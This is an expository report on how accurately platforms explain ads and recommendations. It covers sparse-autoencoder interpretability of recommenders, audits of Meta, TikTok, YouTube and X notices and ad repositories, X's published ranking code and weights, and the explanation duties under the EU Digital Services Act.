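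Xia and colleagues tried replacing the autoencoder in SAERec with k-means clustering, a simpler method that puts each review in a single group. On beauty products, the share of customers whose next purchase appeared in the top 20 recommendations fell from 14.3% to 13.5%. They suggest that one review can express several wishes, which a single group can't represent.

A second autoencoder might not find the same units as the first, because training starts from random numbers and different sets of units may reconstruct the same embeddings about equally well. Klenitskiy and colleagues noticed that the average correlation between units and genres varied between runs, so they averaged five runs for each setting. Some runs therefore give more readable units than others, but they didn't report whether the *Star Wars* unit came back each time. Alfasi and colleagues trained a nested and an ordinary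 autoencoder on the same embeddings, each with 50 units. The top-10 lists from the two reconstructions shared 87.5% of their products on average, so the choice of autoencoder alone changed about one recommendation in eight. Before relying on a unit, an auditor should train several autoencoders and check that it keeps appearing.

### From small models to production

All of these recommenders are small. The transformers have two or three layers and pass along 64 numbers at a time. The largest model, a MultVAE that Spišák and colleagues trained on the Million Song Dataset, has about 260 million parameters, judging by the sizes of its layers. Meta's main advertising model has trillions, thousands of times as many. Size alone may not rule out using sparse autoencoders on such a model, since researchers have trained them on leading language models. The computing required needn't rule it out either.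 Training took Ahmadov and Mansoury less than 45 minutes per dataset, and they consider their method suitable for production.

Klenitskiy and colleagues work at a laboratory of the Russian bank Sber, and Spišák and one co-author work at Recombee, which sells recommendation software. However, both teams used public datasets, and none of the studies, including theirs, reports a test on a live service.

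A live system would also keep changing after the autoencoder was trained. The coordinates of embeddings can change almost completely from one version of a recommender to the next, as they did at Netflix. An autoencoder trained on the first version would give wrong results on the second, and its "cooking" unit might become active for people who watch golf. Engineers could align each new version with the old one, as Zielnicki and Hsiao did, or train a new autoencoder and check every label again. Meta updates some of its models far too often for engineers to retrain and recheck an autoencoder each time.

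## Are the explanations that platforms show their users accurate and useful?

Platforms explain ads and recommendations to users in notices a few lines long, which open from a menu beside an ad or a video. According to *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026), ad notices on the large platforms generally name the advertiser, give one or more reasons for showing the ad, and offer controls, such as a link for hiding the ad or editing a list of interests. Feed explanations give similar reasons for ordinary posts and videos. Nobody outside the company can compare either kind of explanation with the model itself, so auditors have had to test them indirectly.

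### How Meta's notice has changed

Meta's ad notice is the oldest. The company, then called Facebook, launched it as part of ad preferences, a tool that explained why a person was seeing an ad and let them add or remove interests (Facebook, 2014). A few years later, a typical notice began "One reason you're seeing this ad" and named one interest the advertiser wanted to reach. It then added that there "may be other reasons", such as the person's age and location (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018, *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*).

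In 2019 Facebook expanded the ad notice and introduced a similar one for posts from friends, pages and groups. In *Why Am I Seeing This?*, Sethuraman (2019) called this the first time the company had put information about ranking directly into the app. According to Information Today's *Slave to the algorithm?*, the reasons given for a post could include how the person had responded to earlier posts from the same friend or group and to the same kind of media, such as video, and how popular the post was within the group. TikTok later added a "Why this video?" panel, which Social Media Today describes as giving a couple of possible reasons, qualified by the words "may include".

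Until 2023, Meta's notice explaining why a user was shown an ad mostly covered the advertiser's choices. *Increasing Our Ads Transparency* (Pavón, 2023) announced a second section, about Meta's own models. It summarises, by topic, the user activity that "may inform the machine learning models" behind the ads, such as liking a post or visiting a sports website. The change reached Instagram's main feed in October 2023, Stories in May 2024 and Reels in April 2025.

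Cai, Shenoy and Gupta (2023), three of the engineers who built this version, report in *Algorithmic Transparency in Personalized Advertising* that it was difficult because the ad models connect activity and ads in unintuitive ways, the system chains several models together, and the explanation had to appear within one or two seconds. The time limit alone rules out deleting thousands of past actions one at a time and rerunning the model after each.

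In June 2026, an update to *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta's Ads Products* (Pavón, 2025) announced the latest addition, an "About this ad" panel in the same menu. The panel shows whether the advertiser made the ad with AI tools and, where available, who paid for it. This helps people judge the ad but adds nothing about why they were shown it.

Benzaamia and colleagues traced these changes in 38,011 Facebook notices that volunteers in Germany received between September 2017 and March 2025. The early notices gave explicit values, such as an age range and a city, and attributed every choice to the advertiser. The format introduced in 2023 separates the advertiser's choices from Meta's inferences, which makes it clearer who decided what. But it relies more on broad topics and gives less information about where the data came from. The researchers write that details such as a person's employer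 and education disappeared. Their table of the underlying data lists both through 2025, however, so the loss of detail may be smaller than they suggest.

### Ads whose targeting the auditors knew

The most direct way to check an ad notice is to buy the ad. Andreou and colleagues first asked 35 co-workers and relatives to install a browser extension, which recorded 26,173 different ads and their notices. The main part of each notice named at most one targeting attribute. The advertisers might have chosen only one, so the researchers bought their own ads, promoting holidays in Saarbrücken and Nice. They targeted small audiences that included their volunteers and bid about €25 per thousand showings, when Facebook suggested €7 to €8. Of 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer.

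In 79 of those campaigns, the researchers specified two or three attributes and showed the ads only to people who had all of them, but the notice still gave only one.

Facebook seemed to choose that attribute by a fixed rule. When the attributes were of the same type, all 52 notices, from 23 campaigns, showed the most common one. For example, an ad aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) had a notice that mentioned only video games. When the types differed, the order of priority was demographic attributes, interests, membership of a customer list, and then behaviour.

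This rule tends to select the least informative reason, because an attribute that most people share does little to explain why one person saw the ad. It also let advertisers hide a sensitive choice by adding a very common attribute of the same type, such as using Facebook on a mobile device, which two billion people did. The audience would hardly change, but the notice would mention the phone instead of the sensitive attribute.

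Some notices also included reasons that the advertiser had never chosen. The researchers set no location in 65 campaigns, yet every notice suggested that they might want to reach people in the place where the user was at the time. Andreou and colleagues call these notices misleading rather than incorrect, because Facebook wrote only that the advertiser "may" have chosen the location. The notices never included attributes that the researchers had used to exclude people. When they used an attribute from the data broker Acxiom, the notice named Acxiom but not the attribute.

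The ad preferences page had similar gaps. It gave 9,929 explanations for the interests Facebook had inferred about the volunteers, and 97% were vague. A typical explanation was that the user had liked a page related to the interest, but it didn't name the page. For 24 of the 35 volunteers, ad notices also cited attributes (205 in all) that had never appeared on their preferences page.

The campaigns produced dozens of incomplete notices, which is enough to prove that Facebook's notices can be incomplete, but a group of 35 acquaintances can't show how often this happened across its user base. The rule for choosing the attribute is less certain, and the researchers say only that their results suggest it.

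Notices are no longer limited to one attribute. A sample notice in *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) lists two interests, an age range and a country. Checking whether such lists are complete would require buying ads again. Benzaamia and colleagues instead examined the wording of Meta's recent notices, and found that 98.6% of the reasons on Facebook and 99.6% on Instagram gave specific values, such as an age range. These figures don't measure whether the reasons were accurate.

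### Accounts whose behaviour the auditors knew

Auditors can't check feed explanations by buying ads, because no advertiser is involved in them, but they can run automated accounts and record everything those accounts do. *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) did this on TikTok and compared the app's explanations with the accounts' behaviour and the details of each video. One account had never posted a comment, yet TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended. Some generic reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country, appeared in every explanation.

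The explanation cited comments, but the account had never made any. This is stronger evidence of inaccuracy than a missing reason would be, because a short explanation has to leave something out, but a faithful one can't cite an action that never took place. The explanation is still wrong even with the words "may include", which only allow for doubt about which of a person's actions mattered.

The 34% figure applies to TikTok at the time the researchers collected their data. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier studies of what personalises the feed and found that the results had changed significantly in three years. It also found that TikTok may ignore likes and follows from some test accounts. Automated accounts could therefore get different explanations from those real people get, but an explanation that cites comments the user never made would be wrong for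 either.

Benzaamia and colleagues examined YouTube, where the notices were by far the vaguest. Broad phrases such as "Your activity" made up 98.9% of YouTube's reasons, and 84% of the reasons did not show whether the advertiser or Google had made the choice. The researchers used four new test profiles: one signed out, one with ad personalisation off, one with personalisation on but search history off, and one with both on. Each profile ran the same 60 searches, for things like car rental and online banking.

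Eleven ads appeared for all four profiles. On these ads, the profile with both settings on got notices that cited its search terms, while the other three got notices that cited only the time of day and general location. Benzaamia and colleagues conclude that YouTube used the searches in every case but disclosed this only to some users. That is the most likely explanation, but every profile in the experiment made searches, so some of the ads might have appeared without them.

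### Notices compared with public records

Very large platforms in the European Union must also publish repositories of the ads they run. If a notice and the public record for the same ad disagree, at least one is incomplete or wrong. Benzaamia and colleagues compared the two for notices from September 2024 to March 2025, drawn from a total of 48,511 across Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X.

They found that 46.5% of the attributes in Google's notices were missing from its repository, as were 28.9% of those in X's notices. The table breaks these figures down using the paper's counts and percentages. A lookalike audience consists of people who resemble an advertiser's customers or followers. Retargeting means showing ads to people who have already dealt with the advertiser.

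| Reason in the notice | Missing from Google's repository | Missing from X's repository |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 0 of 189 | 0 of 1,427 |
| Age, gender and other demographics | none in the notices | 4 of 1,064 |
| Interests and behaviour | 33 of 79 | 175 of 257 |
| Customer lists | 0 of 1 | 409 of 440 |
| Lookalike audiences | 41 of 41 | 429 of 432 |
| Retargeting | none in the notices | 57 of 84 |
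| Time of day | 131 of 131 | none in the notices |
| Keywords and other context | none in the notices | 0 of 9 |
| Total | 205 of 441 | 1,074 of 3,713 |

Google's total overstates the problem, because nearly two thirds of the missing attributes are times of day, which explain little about why an ad reached one person rather than another. Without them, the share falls to about 24%. The total is also based on only 189 YouTube ads, the 6% of the sample that the researchers could match to a single entry in the repository.

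X's total, by contrast, makes the record look better than it is, because location and demographics make up two thirds of the attributes and almost always match. Customer lists and lookalike audiences, which depend on data about particular people, are almost entirely absent. However, X publishes its targeting terms without labels, so the researchers had to guess the type of each one, for example by treating account names as a sign of lookalike targeting. Even where both sources mentioned interests, the details often differed. An explanation might cite an interest in data centres while the repository listed laptop and desktop computers.

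For Meta's ads, the repository gave only age, gender and location. The ages and genders all matched those in the notices, and the repository's locations were sometimes more precise. But it included none of the 422 interest-based reasons in the matched notices, and it was missing 48% of the Facebook ads and 9% of the Instagram ads that the researchers looked up.

*Stress Testing Advertising Repositories* (April 2026), a more recent report by the Austrian institute ÖIAT, rates Meta's repository the best of the four it tested and considers its targeting information sufficient. It isn't sufficient for an auditor, since those three attributes can't show that an advertiser targeted people by interest. Google's repository still revealed only broad categories of targeting. It showed whether an advertiser had used demographic information, for example, but not whether that meant age or gender. TikTok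 had agreed in December 2025 to publish more about targeting and to improve its search tool, but had not yet made any of these changes. Snapchat's repository had been barely usable until an update that same month. ÖIAT didn't test X, which the European Commission has fined €120 million, partly over its repository.

### The advertiser's choices and the platform's

Even a complete and correct list of the advertiser's choices would leave out much of how an ad reaches someone. Suppose a shoe shop targets every adult in Germany and can afford 50,000 showings. A notice reading "adults who live in Germany" would be accurate for everyone who saw the ad, but also for the tens of millions who didn't. It would be a valid counterfactual explanation, because the ad wouldn't have appeared if the person had lived in France. But a user probably wants to know why they saw the ad and their neighbour of the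 same age didn't. That depends on the estimated action rates and the auction, which are part of delivery.

Andreou and colleagues knew about this gap. They divided the process of showing an ad into the platform's inferences about users, the advertiser's choice of audience, and the matching of users with ads. They studied the first two and left matching for future work, because it also depends on every competing advertiser and every other available user. This limit was reasonable in 2018, since advertisers often specified their audiences in detail.

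Advertisers now leave more of the targeting to the platform. Castleman and Korolova describe how Meta removed thousands of targeting categories between 2022 and 2024, after legal settlements and public pressure, and introduced Advantage+ audience, a tool that doesn't require advertisers to specify interests or demographics. Meta's software looks for likely customers using data such as past purchases, browsing, and the ads that similar people responded to. The model that then ranks the ads uses sequences of events, and Meta's examples include the ads a person recently engaged with and the pages they liked. A notice that lists the advertiser's choices therefore gives users very little information when the advertiser has left most of them to Meta.

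The effect seems to be visible in local advertising. Castleman and Korolova collected 3,868 ads from 201 people in the United States and identified those for local services, such as events or health care in a particular town. For 67% of these, the notice gave only generic targeting, such as an age range and "United States". An ad for a clinic in one town is unlikely to reach people at random across the country, so the notice probably leaves out something important. The researchers can't tell which advertisers used Advantage+, but they present it as one likely cause. Their categories also cover only the advertiser's side of the notice, so the count may miss topics that Meta listed under the person's own activity.

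*Discrimination through Optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) showed that Facebook could deliver job and housing ads to audiences skewed by gender and race even when the advertiser's targeting was neutral. Castleman and Korolova cite it along with later audits that also found unequal delivery of job, housing and education ads.

A notice can't reveal this kind of skew, however accurate it is. If a job ad goes mostly to men, each man who opens the notice may be told, accurately, that the employer wanted to reach adults in his country. A woman who never gets the ad gets no notice. The skew shows up only in totals, which is why repositories matter. Meta's repository lists how many people each ad reached by age, gender and location, so an auditor can detect some kinds of skew, but not the cause.

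Ad repositories can also list targeting choices that the advertiser didn't make. Benzaamia and colleagues bought a YouTube campaign in France and selected only a location, which Google requires, while allowing Google's software to optimise the audience. The public record then listed location, demographic information and contextual signals, all as the advertiser's choices. Either Google's software added the last two and the repository wrongly attributed them to the advertiser, or nobody used them and the record was false. This was a single campaign, and the researchers couldn't repeat the test on X because X didn't approve them as advertisers in time, but it shows that an auditor can't treat an entry in Google's repository as proof of what an advertiser chose. If the ad had been for housing, the landlord could have come under suspicion for a decision that Google's software made.

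The "Your activity" part of Meta's notice does address delivery, and about a third of the reasons that Benzaamia and colleagues collected on Instagram came from the platform's inferences. But Castleman and Korolova describe the topics in "Your activity" as the output of models similar to the ones that deliver the ads. The topics are therefore a post-hoc explanation, and only Meta has the histories and the model needed to test whether it is faithful.

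### Do the explanations help people?

An incomplete notice could still be useful if it led people to a setting that worked. Facebook's "See less" control lets users ask for fewer ads on a topic, and the company promises on its help page to show them fewer such ads and to stop targeting them based on an interest in the topic. Castleman and Korolova tested the control in early 2024 with 110 parents of young children and 91 people who had dieted. They randomly assigned half of the parents to mark "See less" for parenting, and 46 did so. They randomly assigned half of the people who had dieted to mark it for body weight control, and 28 did so. Everyone submitted up to 22 ads over three rounds, about a week apart.

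The researchers gave each ad a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how closely it related to the topic. The table shows the average score as a percentage, before anyone used the control and a week after.

| Group | Before | A week after |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, used "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, did not | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Weight control, used "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Weight control, did not | 2.9% | 16.1% |

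Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, and Castleman and Korolova conclude that the control is ineffective, but their data don't establish that. For both topics, the people who used "See less" did better than those who didn't, as they would if the control had a modest effect. With 46 and 28 users and seven or eight ads per person in each round, the study could easily have missed such an effect. The rise in weight-control ads also has an obvious cause, since the researchers had asked participants with no related ads to visit the websites of companies such as WeightWatchers. The results do show that marking a topic doesn't reliably get rid of ads about it.

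The control also seemed to work less well for the people most likely to need it. Among those who marked parenting, the score for women aged 25 to 45 rose from 15.5% to 18.3%, while for everyone else it fell from 18.7% to 4.1%. After correction for multiple tests, this difference was significant only at the 10% level. One possible reason is that a delivery model can still predict an interest in nappies from someone's age, gender and browsing after they have removed "parenting" from their interests.

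The notices did little to help these users. In the last round, participants received 222 ads related to their topic, and most of the notices listed only generic targeting criteria. A user who asked to see less about dieting and then got another diet ad might read that the advertiser wanted to reach adults in the United States. That doesn't tell them which setting to change or why their request failed.

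TikTok offers a similar control for videos. *When 'For You' Isn't for You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that marking a video "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit way to reduce a topic, but that TikTok had put the option where users wouldn't expect it. Once the test accounts stopped marking videos, the unwanted topic often came to dominate their feeds again. Users had already complained that the control didn't work. The paper discusses this complaint as an example of a folk theory, an account of the algorithm that users develop among themselves. The users were partly right, though they wouldn't have learned that from TikTok's own explanations.

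People can like an explanation that doesn't help them. *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl, 2000) measured persuasion, by showing people different explanations for a film and asking how likely they would be to see it. *Explaining Recommendations* (Bilgic and Mooney, 2005) proposed a stricter test, in which people rated a book from the explanation alone and again after looking at the book itself. A good explanation makes the two ratings agree. Explanations based on how similar readers had rated the book tended to make people overestimate it, so a persuasive explanation can still mislead people about the item.

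Recent work on platform notices has mostly gone back to asking people for their opinions. In *Understanding the "Why"* (Alam, Rehman and colleagues, 2026), 120 people read written scenarios with explanations from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, and rated them on qualities such as clarity, trust and how easily they could act on them. People who knew more about algorithms gave higher ratings, and this knowledge mattered more than the platform or style of explanation. Participants were generally satisfied, but many doubted that the platforms fully disclose how their algorithms work.

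Alam and colleagues conclude that users need more algorithmic literacy as well as better design. Literacy may help people understand a notice, but it wouldn't help them detect that Facebook had left out two of three targeting attributes, or that YouTube had omitted a search term. The ratings also don't measure whether anyone understood their feed better. A test closer to Bilgic and Mooney's would give people a notice, ask them to predict which ads they would see after changing one setting, and compare their predictions with the ads they then saw.

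## How much does publishing the source code explain?

Source code can set out every step between opening an app and seeing a feed, while an ad notice has room for only a few reasons. In March 2023, X, then called Twitter, became the first very large platform to publish its recommender code in such detail. Robison (2023) reported that its owner, Elon Musk, presented this as radical transparency and said that anyone would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". X has since replaced that system with one that relies far more on a trained model, and published three versions of the new code in 2026. Readers can therefore compare how much source code explains when engineers wrote many of the rules and when training produced most of them.

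### The 2023 code

Engineers had designed many of the signals in the older system. One program, TweepCred, gave each account a reputation from 0 to 100 based on who followed whom. Another, SimClusters, sorted about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities. Some rules were easy to read. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that the 2023 code multiplied a post's score by 4 if its author had a paid blue checkmark and the viewer followed that author, and by 2 if the viewer didn't. A user who saw many posts from strangers with checkmarks could find part of the reason in the code.

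But outsiders couldn't calculate the score that these multipliers applied to. CSMaP, a New York University centre that studies social media and politics, pointed out that the release lacked key parameters, input features and all the data. A separate file did list ranking weights, which made a predicted reply worth 27 times as much as a predicted like. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned that platforms change such weights often, and that Twitter had already updated the file once since the release.

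Bekavac and Mayer audited the September 2025 version, which had grown to about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to either published code or something X had left out. In 13 places, code that the feed uses depended on something missing.

One example is a reply by a paying user, scored for someone who doesn't follow that user. The rule that drops posts more than 48 hours old is fully readable in the code. An unpublished model then predicts 15 engagement probabilities, and the code combines them using weights that are all 0.0 in the published version, because X sets the real values elsewhere. Two multipliers of 0.75, one for strangers' posts and one for replies, then cut the score to 56.25% of its original value, unless X has changed those settings too. Someone reading the published code could therefore learn the default discount but not the score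 it was applied to.

A large release can also mislead its readers. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings that no file defined. These belonged to 2023 code that the feed no longer used, but they looked like further omissions. The boosts for paying authors were also gone or no longer ran, so a reader who found a leftover one might have wrongly concluded that X still applied it.

### What the 2026 releases added

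Musk promised in January 2026 to publish all the code that selects posts and ads, and to do so again every four weeks, according to PPC Land (2026). The large releases came months apart.

| Release | What it added | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | The architecture of the new system | Ranking weights, a trained model, training data |
| May 2026 | A small trained model, code for placing ads, software for classifying posts | Ranking weights, the production model's parameters, training data |
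| August 2026 | Production ranking weights, filters, and the code that trains and runs the model | The production model's parameters, training data, Grok-based moderation systems |

Paul reports in *X open sources Grok-based For You recommendation algorithm under Apache-2.0 license* that the January repository had about 100 files and just under 10,000 lines. It could be this short because a model called Phoenix now did most of the work of choosing posts. X adapted Phoenix from Grok-1, a language model made by the AI company xAI. X explains in the repository's introduction, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), that Phoenix reads a person's past likes, replies and other actions, then predicts what they will do with each new post.

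While ranking, Phoenix can compare each post with the person's history but not with the other candidates. A post therefore gets the same prediction whichever posts it competes with, so an explanation of that prediction can leave the competitors out. Outsiders could hardly have learned this from watching their feeds.

The May release included a small trained version of Phoenix, which let anyone run retrieval and ranking from start to finish. This version has two transformer layers and embeddings of 256 numbers, and the download is about 3 gigabytes. Two layers of that size normally hold fewer than two million parameters, which take up a few megabytes, so most of the download is probably embedding tables.

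In August X made the repository 10 to 15 times larger. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of the release, reports that the repository contains the code X uses to train and run Phoenix in production, along with synthetic data and reduced configurations for people who want to experiment. X still has not published the production model's trained parameters or the real behaviour data. The training code shows how a missed click changes an embedding, but not which clicks X's users missed or what numbers resulted.

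In January and again in May, X claimed to have removed every hand-engineered feature. That claim is about the inputs that Phoenix uses to judge relevance. X said only that it had removed "most heuristics", and many hand-written rules remain. The August code drops posts older than 48 hours, multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75 and lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly. Another rule can lift a new author's post to around 15th place if the post is less than a day old and has had few views. SimClusters is also back in the published code. People still set the ranking weights too. The engineer behind Machine Learning At Scale had assumed that the hand-tuned weighted sum was gone, but found it in the May code, with 22 weighted actions.

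### Calculating a score

X combines Phoenix's predictions in much the same way as Instagram's Explore combines its own:

Score = Σ weight × P(action)

The sum includes every action Phoenix predicts. In the August configuration, a like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, and a reply, quote or share by direct message 5 each. Sharing a post by copying its link has a weight of 20. The negative weights are much larger: −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for a report.

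The weight for following the author is evidently 4 in the code. Antipov gives that figure, as does *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026), which lists the values in the repository's settings file. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* gives 8, which is the ratio of that weight to the weight for a like.

Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. The weight for a report is 468 times as large as the weight for a like, and some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a correction to the code the next day. X also explained that a report needs a large weight to have any effect because it is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like.

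Suppose Phoenix predicted only four actions for two posts:

| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: contribution | Post B: probability | Post B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.0500 | 0.20 | 0.1000 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.0500 | 0.002 | 0.0100 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.0200 | 0.0005 | 0.0100 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.0234 | 0.0005 | −0.1170 |
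| Score | | | 0.0966 | | 0.0030 |

This viewer is twice as likely to like post B, yet post A scores about 32 times as high. The whole gap comes from a difference of four predicted reports in 10,000 showings, since B would also score 0.0966 if it had A's report probability. This explanation of the step is complete and faithful.

The code doesn't explain why Phoenix predicted more reports for B. People with similar histories may have reported similar posts, or the estimate may be wrong, since probabilities this small are hard to get right. According to X's comments in the code, a report mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who made it, and it counts only if that person saw the post in their home feed. This narrows the possibilities a little, because a group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should have much less effect. Finding out what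 led to the prediction for B would require testing the production model with this viewer's history, and outsiders have neither. For a real post, they also lack probabilities like those in the table.

The weights are also only indirect evidence of X's priorities. According to a comment in the settings file, they reflect both how much X values an action and how rare the action is. Copied links have 40 times the weight of likes, but in the example they add less to post A's score than likes do, because Phoenix predicts 100 times fewer of them.

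### Preferences in the code and in the model

X's case for publishing its code is that outsiders can run it and propose changes, as well as read it. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, described the ranking and scoring systems as ones "you can even run yourself outside the company". He also said that X's engineers would consider changes the public proposes.

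Researchers can use such code to see how changing a weight reorders posts with known probabilities, or train a version of Phoenix on their own data to see what this kind of model tends to learn. But a small model trained by X, or a model trained on other data, may rank posts differently from the one that ranks the live feed. Researchers outside the company can therefore study the design by running the code, but they can't reproduce what a particular person saw.

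In *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* (January 2026), Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg argues that the new code is less transparent than the old. He writes that earlier versions openly showed preferences, including one for Musk's own posts, and that such preferences are now part of the trained model. Musk would no longer need to ask programmers to add a political slant. The model would only have to learn that anger keeps people on the platform, since, in Wiedemann's view, populist and right-wing accounts get a disproportionate share of angry reactions.

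Boosts for paying accounts illustrate the first part of his argument. In 2023, a reader could point to the multiplier of 4 and object to it. By 2025, the explicit boost no longer ran, but the ranking model took the author's verification status as an input. Bekavac and Mayer could not tell from the code whether this input raised or lowered a post's score. The model's parameters could favor paying accounts as strongly as the old multiplier did, without any line of code showing it.

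Wiedemann wrote before X published the ranking weights, and the August release addresses some of his points. It shows that X chose to give a reply ten times the weight of a like, which rewards angry replies as much as friendly ones. It does not show what Phoenix has learned about which posts provoke which people. His claim about a right-wing slant is a prediction about how the system behaves, so reading the code can neither confirm nor refute it.

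Testing it requires real feeds. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes research, reported in August 2026, in which 715 Americans installed a browser extension that recorded both their "For You" feed and the feed of accounts they follow. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's stated values, and the effect was stronger for Democrats. Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, suspects the cause is the heavy weight the algorithm gives to replies, which make up less than 7% of interactions. The researchers don't know why Democrats were more affected. X may have more right-wing content, or Democrats may respond more to posts they disagree with. Both explanations fit Wiedemann's point that a slant could arise without anyone instructing the system to favor a side.

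X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, replied that the findings were out of date. He agreed that predicted replies had been the largest cause of the problem, and said X had since given them a "15x boost" on friends' posts. The published code instead adds 15 to the reply weight of 5 when two people follow each other, making it four times as large. Either Bier was being imprecise or the live setting differs from the published one. People outside X could notice this discrepancy only because X published the weights.

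### Moderation and "Under the Hood"

A post's ranking matters only if the post gets past X's filters. The August code lists the labels these filters use, such as spam, malicious links and hate speech, and what each label does. Some labels keep a post out of recommendations to strangers but leave it visible to the author's followers. Antipov notes that this would explain why some authors keep getting reactions from their regular audience while new views suddenly stop.

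The code explains much less about how a post earns a label. X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules. The company's reason, Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, is that spammers and other bad actors could use the details to avoid detection. That is a good reason to keep exact prompts and thresholds private, but a weaker one for withholding how often each system makes mistakes, since a spammer would learn very little from that.

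Bekavac and Mayer found the same gap in the older repository, where Grok could label posts as "spam", "low quality" or "slop" without a published definition of these terms. Publishing the prompts and even the model wouldn't fully close this gap, because a language model may label the same post differently on a second run. An auditor would also need the labels that X stored at the time.

X announced a tool called "Under the Hood" along with the August code. It lets authors download a file with summary figures on any labels that X applied to their account or posts over the past month and that could limit their reach. For now, X is piloting it with a random selection of accounts that are at least a year old and posted at least ten times in the previous month. An author can learn from the file that X applied a spam label, then look up in the code what that label does.

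The file still doesn't include the reason for the label, and its figures are totals, so an author with many posts may not be able to tell which one was affected. It also can't explain a low ranking. Post B ranked low because of predicted reports, without any label, so its author could have almost no reach even though the file shows no labels. To explain that, X would have to show authors the average predicted probabilities for their posts. The tool also doesn't show viewers why a post appeared in their feed.

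### Does the published code run the live feed?

Since August, nobody outside X appears to have published a test of whether the code matches the live feed. X let outside specialists in recommender systems review the code before its release, but reading code can't establish what the company's servers run, a doubt Slashdot's readers raised as soon as they saw the news. Bekavac and Mayer's November audit covers the older repository, which X's Help Center still referred to. They also stress that outsiders can't confirm that published code is the code in use. The study of 715 users measured live feeds but didn't compare them with the code, and X has since changed the reply weight.

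X's descriptions suggest that the published code may differ from the system it runs. Its earlier notes on *Phoenix* described the published model as example code, "representative of the model used internally" with some exceptions. The August release contains production code, but some of its settings depend on which experiment a user is in.

Outsiders could check the fixed rules fairly easily. If the system removes posts older than 48 hours before it ranks the rest, test accounts should never find an older post among the ranked ones in their feeds. A single clear exception would prove that the running system differs from the published code, though finding none would show only that this rule is real. Checking the learned scores would require X's cooperation. The company could save a random sample of feed requests, with the exact parameters and settings in use at the time, and let an auditor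 rerun them and compare the resulting order of posts with the order users received.

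## What explanations does the law require?

X can choose how much code to publish, but European Union law sets a minimum for what platforms must explain. The *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) mostly requires general statements about how a recommender or ad system works. The older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can entitle a person to an explanation of a single automated decision, but only if the decision seriously affects them.

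### Duties under the Digital Services Act

| Article | What the platform must provide | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | The main parameters that determined who sees an ad, and how to change them | The person seeing the ad |
| 27 | The main parameters of a recommender, and the reasons for their relative importance | Anyone who reads the terms and conditions |
| 38 | At least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling | Users |
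| 39 | A searchable repository of ads, which keeps each ad until a year after its last showing | The public |
| 40 | Data, and an explanation of the algorithms on request | Regulators, with data also going to approved researchers |

Articles 38 to 40 apply only to very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their interests. A feed that just listed the newest posts would involve no profiling, so it would satisfy Article 38.

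Only Article 26 requires an explanation of why a particular person saw a particular item. Someone who wants to know why a golf video appeared in their feed gets only the general statement under Article 27, which is the same for every user.

The two advertising duties also differ in scope. Article 26 covers the parameters that determine who receives an ad, which seems broad enough to include delivery as well as targeting. Article 39 covers only the groups the advertiser meant to reach or exclude. The repository must also state how many people an ad reached, but it only has to break this down by country, for the targeted groups. If an employer targets all adults and the platform's model shows the ad mostly to men, the repository doesn't have to show the skew. Meta's repository also lists audiences by gender, which the law doesn't require.

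The DSA's wording stresses readability more than faithfulness. Platforms must identify the parameters behind an ad in a "clear, concise and unambiguous manner" and describe their recommenders in "plain and intelligible language". Only the duty to keep an ad repository explicitly requires reasonable efforts to keep the information accurate and complete. Article 26 also requires "meaningful information", which a false ad notice could hardly provide, but the DSA doesn't specify how to test whether a notice matches the model.

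Regulators can find out the most, because they can require very large platforms to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms. Researchers can get data that isn't public, but only to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights. A study of whether job ads reach women and men equally should qualify, since those rights include non-discrimination. A study of why golf videos go to one viewer and not another probably wouldn't. A platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets and offer other data instead, but the regulator decides whether to accept.

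### What could a truthful statement of "main parameters" say?

In the DSA, a parameter is a criterion for choosing content, not one of the numbers inside a model. The law firm Freshfields' guide, *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, gives watch history, time spent, location and user ratings as examples, and notes that platforms needn't disclose every parameter.

This idea suits a recommender with inputs that engineers built by hand. They could list "past click rate on golf" and measure how much worse the predictions became without it. Meta's newer model instead takes a sequence of 16,000 actions as input. The obvious description of such a model is that its recommendations depend mainly on a person's past activity, but that is also true of most other recommenders.

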